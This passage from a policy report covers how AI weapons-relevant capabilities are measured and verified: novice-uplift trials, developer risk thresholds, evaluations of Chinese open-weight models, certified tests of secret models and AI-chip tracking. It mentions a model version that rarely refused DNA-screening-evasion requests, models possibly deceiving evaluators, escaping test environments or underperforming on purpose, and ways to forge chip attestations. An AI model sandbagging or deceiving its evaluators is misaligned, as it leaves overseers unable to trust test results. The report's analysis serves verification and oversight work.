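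A later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested novices on biology tasks that can be done entirely at a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which is above the specialists' average. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. The study shows that novices can get expert answers from a model, at least when someone else has written the question.

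### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial to test whether beginners could turn such answers into laboratory results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

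The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no scientific instruction. Their five tasks represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

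The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without access (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without them or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

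Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

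Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the group that had models thought less of them by the end than in the second week. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong.

### How many people a trial needs

Active Site's main result is weak because so few people succeeded. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, and that a model would raise this to 10%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

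n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The trial would need about 860 people. On Active Site's schedule, they would together spend more than 130,000 hours in the laboratory.

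Active Site tested only for an improvement, which lowers the critical value from 1.96 to 1.645 and the required sample to about 340 people per group. Its groups had 77 and 76 people. By the same calculation, a trial of that size would detect a rise from 5% to 10% only about one time in three. Hong and colleagues calculated a similar figure from their own results, a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

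The researchers had expected the tasks to be easier. They assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, and 75 people per group are enough to detect a difference that large. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated success, predicting 12% and 27%.

A trial of affordable size can therefore find a very large effect but will usually miss a doubling. It needs only about 46 people per group to tell 5% from 25%. A large reprocessing plant has a similar problem, since its accounts can balance while 30 significant quantities are missing. In both cases, "nothing found" means little until someone works out the smallest change the method could have detected.

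Testers can learn more from the same number of people by counting intermediate steps, as Active Site did, or by choosing tasks at which about half of the beginners succeed. However, the result then covers only a stage of the work. A group can complete more steps and still fail at the whole task, although Hong and colleagues note that people who reach later steps may be more likely to succeed in the end.

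### Benchmarks against the laboratory

Some people argue, reasonably, that a model has crossed a threshold when it outscores virologists on virology questions. A beginner's great disadvantage is not knowing what to do when an experiment fails, and the VCT tests this knowledge. Beginners can also get this knowledge from a model, since those who had one in the computer-based study scored above the specialists' average.

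Sceptics reply that knowing an answer is different from getting an experiment to work. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In their trial, people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded a picture to a model. Many of the specialists whom Bajema and Zarka surveyed likewise expected the need for tacit knowledge to remain a barrier.

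The details of the trial, however, don't fit that explanation well. Growing cells depends on careful technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, so the researchers expected beginners to find it hard. But more than half of the people with only the internet managed it, and models seemed to help most with this task. The models did much worse at choosing DNA fragments and materials, which depends largely on knowledge. The SecureBio and RAND investigation found similar evidence, and most participants' sessions took place before even GPT-5 came out.

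Active Site's conditions were also easier than those a real group would face. It supplied the building, equipment and materials, and let people work on the stages separately. A weapons programme would have to obtain those resources itself, connect the stages and then work out how to deliver the weapon. These obstacles lower the chance of success with or without a model, so they do not show that a model adds nothing.

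The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models turned beginners into virologists. Its pooled estimate makes an average effect larger than about 2.6-fold unlikely. It provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, and none about what a trained scientist could do with a model. The benchmarks make it hard to argue that current models lack the knowledge, but only more laboratory trials with newer models can settle how much of it a beginner can use.

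### How companies turn results into thresholds

A company that releases a new model every few months can't wait for a trial with 860 participants. For help to beginners, at least, developers have instead assumed that a model crosses the threshold unless they can rule it out. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, applies to a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model meets this threshold, and it treats its leading models as if they do. OpenAI took the same approach in the July 2025 system card for *ChatGPT agent*, rating the product High for biological and chemical risk without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice.

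A company therefore gives a model a rating of CB-1 or High when it cannot show the model to be safe, even if testers have not seen a beginner make something dangerous. This is a sensible rule for switching on safeguards, because a mistake would only block some requests. But the rating does not give a government proof of a weapons capability.

The upper thresholds concern new weapons and more capable users. Anthropic's CB-2 applies if a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, High covers models that help novices create known threats. Critical covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process without human involvement.

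Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has rated any of its current models as reaching its upper threshold for biology or chemistry. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, and the decision also covers Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High but not Critical. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) partly supports OpenAI's rating. SecureBio found a version without biological safeguards highly capable, but the changes from earlier models were mixed and showed no distinct jump. It also found that an early version with the outer filters off rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test.

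Google DeepMind's framework puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a single category. Version 3.1 adds "tracked" levels that start an assessment before a model reaches a critical level, as the newsletter frontierrisk explains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers a model earlier than the current Gemini 4, defined the danger as meaningful uplift that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. It called its estimates of that harm highly uncertain because there are so few historical cases.

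Nuclear weapons get much less attention in the other two frameworks. Anthropic's CB thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the categories OpenAI assessed for GPT-6.2 were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. One reason is that many useful test questions would involve classified information. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic on nuclear risks since 2024, but outsiders cannot examine detailed nuclear results the way they can examine virology results.

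Judgement plays a large part in all of these decisions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not said what higher result would have changed its conclusion. Without a stated trigger, a series of modest improvements can cross the threshold without any single release appearing to do so. Companies can also change the thresholds themselves, as Anthropic did for novel weapons in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). An inspectorate could not easily rely on a threshold when the company it inspects sets it, runs the tests and can revise it.

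### Beginners and state teams

Most uplift trials use beginners, partly because they are easy to recruit and start from a low baseline, which makes improvement easy to see. AI companies also have good reason to worry about beginners, because they have many more of them as customers than weapons scientists. To run a similar trial for a state programme, researchers would need dozens of rare specialists and a task hard enough to challenge them. If that task involved real weapons work, the experiment could break a treaty.

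Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*).

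Testers assess whether a model helps with weapons work by setting harmless problems of similar difficulty. To test Mythos 5.1, the consultancy Frontier Design Group gave five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. They scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the rest, and the best non-specialist beat one of the specialists on every measure. Five teams are too few for a reliable measurement, but the result suggests that a model can make up for much of a missing specialism when the user is already a scientist.

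The exercise for Mythos 5.2 was larger, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In the passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second considered the task impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

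Time saved is a more useful measure for a state programme than a success rate, because a state with enough scientists and money might succeed anyway. Analysts can include the saving in an estimate of breakout time, the time the programme still needs to reach a usable weapon. The saving would shorten breakout time only if planning were delaying the programme. Two weeks off the design work would hardly matter to a state that needed another year to produce enough enriched uranium.

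The gap between what companies test and what treaty monitoring requires is clearest with Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model from 2026. Anthropic placed it below CB-2 but said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Both can be true because CB-2 requires a model to replace scarce experts, not merely help them. But a body judging whether a state was getting closer to a biological weapon would already have reason for alarm if a model could significantly uplift a well-resourced team. The company's safeguards would not protect anyone if the state had built the model itself or stolen the weights.

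*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by the outside reviewer MCNAIR, observes that Anthropic's assessments now concentrate on expert-level work, because the company already assumes that its leading models help people who have basic training. The tests are therefore moving towards the users who are relevant to treaties. The evidence on these expert users is still thinner than the evidence on beginners, and none of it comes from a laboratory trial.

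### Cyber weapons and the Mythos restriction

Hacking ability is easier to test because the whole attack takes place on computers. Testers can give a model a copy of real software and see whether it breaks in. A working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) is direct evidence of hacking ability, whereas a good answer to a virology question only suggests practical ability.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because of the model's skill at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic found the dangerous ability in its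 own tests, and no law required it to respond as it did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, broadly confirmed the advance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The difference matters for weapons because a real intrusion requires an attacker to find a way in, move through a network and recover from mistakes.

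Critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and had been released without causing a disaster. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, concluded that the jump in the model's ability to write exploits was real and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. Project Glasswing had produced a surge of reported flaws, but it had also greatly increased spending on the search, so nobody could say how much of the surge was due to the model.

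The control group is missing here too, even though a test in this field can closely resemble the real act. Estimating uplift would require comparing the same teams, with the same budget, with and without Mythos. Early users told Axios that people still had to direct the model and check its findings (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). A skilled state team could supply that direction more easily than a beginner.

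The restriction on this level of ability lasted only two months. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with filters for dangerous requests. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The restriction gave defenders some time to repair software, but the protection now depends on filters and on vetting customers.

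Companies also set different thresholds for cyber weapons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. In tests with recent flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

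Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the company's upper cyber threshold, which requires a model to run operations fully autonomously, develop new offensive methods and adapt to stay inside a network. Only one of the two leading companies therefore reports a crossed threshold, and the difference may be due as much to their definitions as to their models. Two governments that wanted to compare models would first have to agree on the task, the tools allowed and the passing score.

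## Testing the models of another state

A developer testing its own model has the weights, can switch off the model's refusals and usually wants to know the result. An inspector testing a rival state's model may have none of these advantages. How much the inspector can learn depends mainly on whether the owner has published the weights, sells access to the model or keeps it secret.

### Open-weight models

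Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does this testing. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI usually downloads the weights and runs them on its own cloud servers, so the developer cannot watch the test or substitute a different model. For GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI also repeated two of the developer's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains.

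The table gives scores from four of these evaluations, taken from the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI (2025) on Kimi K2 Thinking, and CAISI (2026) on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The scores in brackets are for a leading American model on the same test, GPT-5 in the first two rows and GPT-5.5 in the last two.

| Chinese model | Published | Hacking puzzles | Software engineering | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
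| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 40% (74%) | 55% (63%) | 79% (87%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 40% (74%) | 56% (63%) | 84% (87%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 32% (71%) | 44% (78%) | 90% (96%) |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 39% (71%) | 42% (78%) | 91% (96%) |

CAISI switched to harder hacking and software tests in 2026, so lower scores in those columns are not evidence of a decline. The Chinese models came close to the American ones on written science questions but stayed far behind on longer practical tasks.

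To turn such scores into a lag in months, CAISI places models and tasks on one scale, much as examiners do with pupils and exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((d − c)/400))

Here c is the model's capability and d is the task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI found that the first American model to reach a level similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro's was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

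DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of only about two months. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. CAISI had fixed its list in advance and included two non-public tests, and DeepSeek's model did badly on both. A model can score well on a public benchmark because its training data contained the questions or very similar ones.

The next evaluation found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, a model about six months older, and matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking. Z.ai had said its model ranked between two later versions of Opus in coding, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished software test.

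Tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, show how much evaluators depend on having the weights. CAISI and Britain's AISI tested it together in July 2026, after its launch but before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only a few hacking tests, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) called the results preliminary. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

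These evaluations are more informative about cyber weapons than about biological ones. CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 recorded how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. These results help in assessing its safeguards, but they don't show how much the model would help a weapons team.

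CAISI is also part of the government of one of the competing states. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its first DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that two heads of CAISI had left since April and asked about press reports that officials had blocked it from publishing some assessments. A Chinese official would have reason to distrust CAISI, but anyone who doubts a published score can download the same weights and repeat the test. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 itself and also found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

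### A minimum capability for everyone

The best open-weight model sets a minimum capability for every state and group that can run it. Monitors can know this minimum without intelligence about a particular group. It never falls, because nobody can recall the copies.

Test scores probably put the minimum slightly too low. CAISI left the models' built-in refusals on, but a user with the weights can remove them. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A weapons team could also retrain a model on its own data.

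However, the hardware needed to run the largest open models limits who can use them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has weights of about 1.56 terabytes and needs dozens of accelerators in the configuration listed by the software company Mozilla, whose report describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who hold it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the best open model for a single server scored 10 points below the top open model on a common index, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. A state can afford the larger machines, but a small group would have to accept a weaker model or rent time from a hosting company, which might notice what the group was doing.

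The latest estimate of the lag in hacking, from October 2026, is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In July, AISI estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in May, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is higher than those figures, and the choice of tests may again explain much of the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Correcting a four-month estimate by that much would bring it close to CAISI's. The lag may also be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in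 late November that it could reach nine months for Chinese models as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Epoch AI puts their average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to fourteen.

With a lag of four to nine months, governments have perhaps half a year after a closed model crosses a dangerous threshold before an open model does the same. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the lag for biological or chemical weapons work, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

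Governments may also learn late what a model can do. The White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models but reportedly no open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An open model could therefore raise the minimum capability available to everyone before any government had examined it.

Testing a country's open models does not show the most that country can do, because a company there may keep its best model for itself and the government may have one that it has never announced.

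### Closed commercial models

An outsider needs the company's permission to test a closed model properly, because the filters on ordinary accounts block many of the requests that matter for weapons.

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows the conditions that used to come with a developer's permission. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR (2026) disclosed that, in return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI would have approved a less favourable one.

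Two later arrangements give assessors more independence. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

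Redactions do little harm if the assessor can say whether they matter. METR did this after a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In another review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on non-public evidence. An international inspectorate could do the same. A government would still have the strongest reason to demand redactions and delays when the findings were bad, so a treaty would have to limit both in advance.

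China relies on regulators to oversee AI models, and its binding rules on generative AI give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. The rules let officials inspect a model's training data, its labelling and the algorithms, and require some companies to complete a security assessment before launch. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, says these duties apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China. In separate, non-binding guidance, a Chinese standards committee addresses the risk of models deceiving their evaluators or breaking out of test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training.

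American assessors see a model during development, but only because the company agreed to give them access. Chinese regulators have the legal power to inspect data and algorithms, but this is a poor substitute for testing what the finished model can do. An inspector may find research on pathogens in the training data, for example, without learning whether the model can use it to solve a problem in the laboratory.

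A foreign government would learn little about a weapons programme from either system. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI answer to no treaty body, and their public reports leave out the details a rival would most want to check. Zhao says China's rules may not clearly cover a company that only publishes model weights, because publishing them may not count as providing a service. By the same logic, the rules would not cover a model that a military laboratory built for its own use.

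### Secret state models

A government that wanted to show its rival that a secret model was harmless would have to do so without handing over the model. Scher and Thiergart discuss this as the third policy goal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They name three difficulties: ensuring that inspectors test the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the tests effective.

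Their main technical aid is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only approved code and hides its contents from whoever operates the machine. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of it. A certified test might go as follows:

1. Both governments inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The host state loads its model into the sealed area, and the inspectors load their encrypted questions.
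3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number, and signs it with a secret key.
4. The program asks the questions, marks the answers and releases only the score and the fingerprint.
5. Inspectors compare the fingerprint with fingerprints from the chips on which the state says it uses the model.

The last step guards against a state that submits a weaker model, but it proves only that the tested model matches the one on those particular chips. The state may be running a better one elsewhere. Every update also changes the fingerprint, so even a short period of further training on weapons data would formally produce a new model. The two sides would have to decide which changes require a new test.

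Test questions need as much protection as model weights. A state that saw the questions beforehand could prepare its model for them, and questions about weapons can be dangerous to share. The other side could learn from a good test of nuclear design knowledge what the examiners consider important and difficult. Each government might write half the test, but neither could check that the other half was fair without reading it. A neutral body could write the whole test if both sides trusted it with sensitive knowledge. The governments could also reduce the damage from a leak by drawing each test at random from a large, secret store of questions.

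Even an honest test can miss some of a model's abilities. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics when CAISI left out a short instruction that Z.ai recommends. For its capability tests, CAISI also relied on the developers of the American models to provide versions without their outer filters. Inspectors of a secret model would need similar cooperation, along with the tools and computing budget that a real weapons team would have. Inspectors could also track how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI did this in its simulated network attacks, giving each model up to 100 million tokens. But when a model got stuck, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

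The weights raise the hardest problem of trust. The host state risks losing a copy of its model if the test runs on the inspectors' machines, but if it runs on the host's machines, the inspectors have to trust chips that the host could have altered. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of the technology soon but warn that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could forge the fingerprint. A Chinese agency would also have reason to hesitate before trusting an American company's security features with a secret model.

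Physical access can make up for some of this. Inspectors could bring machines that both sides had examined, run the test in a room without network connections, and leave the machines for the host to destroy. They would still have to confirm that the model came from the computers the state actually uses. An AI system that both governments trust could instead run the test and report only the verdict, but Scher and Thiergart say this would require favourable advances in the technology. *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 account of their work, adds that models are still improving faster than evaluators can learn to test them, but that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed development.

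### Claims that test results can support

A developer or a model may underperform on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Ordinary mistakes by testers have the same effect. Suppose that inspectors think a model is as likely to have a dangerous ability as to lack it. A model with the ability passes their test 60% of the time, and one without it passes 2% of the time by luck. The chance that the model has the ability then becomes:

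after a pass: 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.02) ≈ 97%

after a fail: 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.98) ≈ 29%

A pass makes it almost certain that the model has the capability, but after a fail there is still a chance of more than one in four that it does. If better access raised the pass rate among capable models from 60% to 95%, the chance after a fail would drop to about 5%. Full access is therefore useful mainly because it makes low scores more credible.

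Tests of an open-weight model can firmly support the claim that anyone with enough hardware has at least a certain ability, and rivals can repeat the tests to settle disputes. For a closed commercial model, a high score is convincing if the assessor was free to publish it. A low score deserves some weight if the assessor had access like METR's at Anthropic, but much less if the assessor had only an ordinary account.

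A certified test could one day show one hostile state that another's model has a dangerous ability, but a government would have little reason to submit a model that it expected to show such an ability. A low score would have some value as part of a wider inspection, alongside interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart consider likely to be effective. No test of a model can show that the state doesn't have a better one. To establish that, inspectors would have to know where the state's chips are and how they are being used.

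## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can estimate a state's computing power by tracking new chips from the factory or by searching for machines already in place. Tracking new chips is much easier because very few companies can make them.

### From factory to rack

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make almost all advanced processors. It also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these processors need.

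Koopmanschap and Barten describe how an agreement could use this concentration. Inspectors would record each AI chip at the foundry and follow it through testing and packaging until technicians installed it in a monitored data centre. The counts should match from one stage to the next. Each type of processor takes a fixed number of memory stacks, so inspectors could use the memory makers' sales to make a second estimate of output. Parties would normally refuse to send chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the scheme, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

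Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to work today, since a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret. They also expect it to hold up fairly well if a violation comes to require fewer chips, because inspectors follow each chip individually. Thieves could still take chips in transit, and a small theft would matter more if fewer chips were needed for a violation.

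Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's counts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists the Chinese foundry SMIC among the handful of companies that make cutting-edge chips. A count based on TSMC's records would miss SMIC's output, so China would have to let inspectors into its factories.

### Registries, location checks and resale reports

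To track chips after delivery, inspectors would need a registry of each chip's serial number, owner and location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. A registry goes out of date whenever an owner sells, moves or scraps a chip. If both the buyer and the seller had to report every resale, inspectors would have a reason to ask questions if only one did.

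Chips suit this kind of accounting because, like fuel assemblies, they are separate numbered items. Inspectors could use the same sampling formula that the IAEA applies to cans of plutonium. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips, and inspectors want a 90% chance of noticing if 100 of them are missing:

n = 10,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/100)) ≈ 228

Inspectors would have to check only 228 chips, which a small team could do in one visit. The check would show that the declared chips were present, but not whether the owner had others elsewhere.

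Between visits, a chip could report roughly where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the most discussed method, which relies on trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

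maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways, and so it cannot be in mainland China. An owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so they cannot make a chip appear nearer than it is. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy.

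Location verification needs little new hardware. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia could add it through a firmware update, and fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for mandatory chip security, estimates about 50 miles (80 km). Either is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

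Location checks also work only while the chip is online. If a smuggler disconnects it, the registry shows only that the chip has stopped responding. This is a useful warning if honest owners rarely disconnect their chips, but it does not reveal where the chip went. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could send correct replies from the approved location while the chip was used elsewhere.

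### A balance for chips

Nobody has a complete registry, but public data allow a rough version of the balance that nuclear inspectors draw up for plutonium. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which estimates how many frontier AI chips exist and who owns them:

chips not traced = chips made − chips traced to an owning company

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

| Group | Chips | Share of all chips made |
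|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Not traced to a company, attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Not traced to a company, other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In data centres that Epoch AI has located (overlaps with the rows above) | about 3 million | 15% |

Many of the 4.5 million untraced chips belong to smaller companies that Epoch AI knows of but has not listed separately, so the total is not evidence of a secret programme. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips with no known owner. They treat this number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

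The bound is very loose. A million H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would complete 10^26 operations in about three days. They would need about 1,000 megawatts (MW) of power, as much as a large power station produces, so they would be hard to hide in one place. A hidden project would more plausibly have a few per cent of the missing chips.

A balance this rough cannot detect a project of that size. A 5% error in the estimate of total production is about a million chips. By the rule used earlier for a reprocessing plant, reliably detecting the loss of 100,000 chips would require a standard error of about 30,000, or 0.15% of all the chips made. Public estimates are far less precise. A registry of serial numbers could be precise enough, because inspectors would match records of individual chips instead of estimating totals.

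Ownership data also reveal little about where chips are. Epoch AI has traced 78% of chips to a company but has located the buildings housing only 15%. It searched only for large facilities, so a wider search would find more. Still, a company with a million registered chips could lend several thousand to a weapons laboratory without changing the ownership figures.

### Tracking under US export controls

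The closest thing to a working chip registry is the paperwork that US export controls produce. The controls are meant to keep advanced chips from China and some other states, so the paperwork covers foreign buyers and gives foreign governments no information about chips in the United States.

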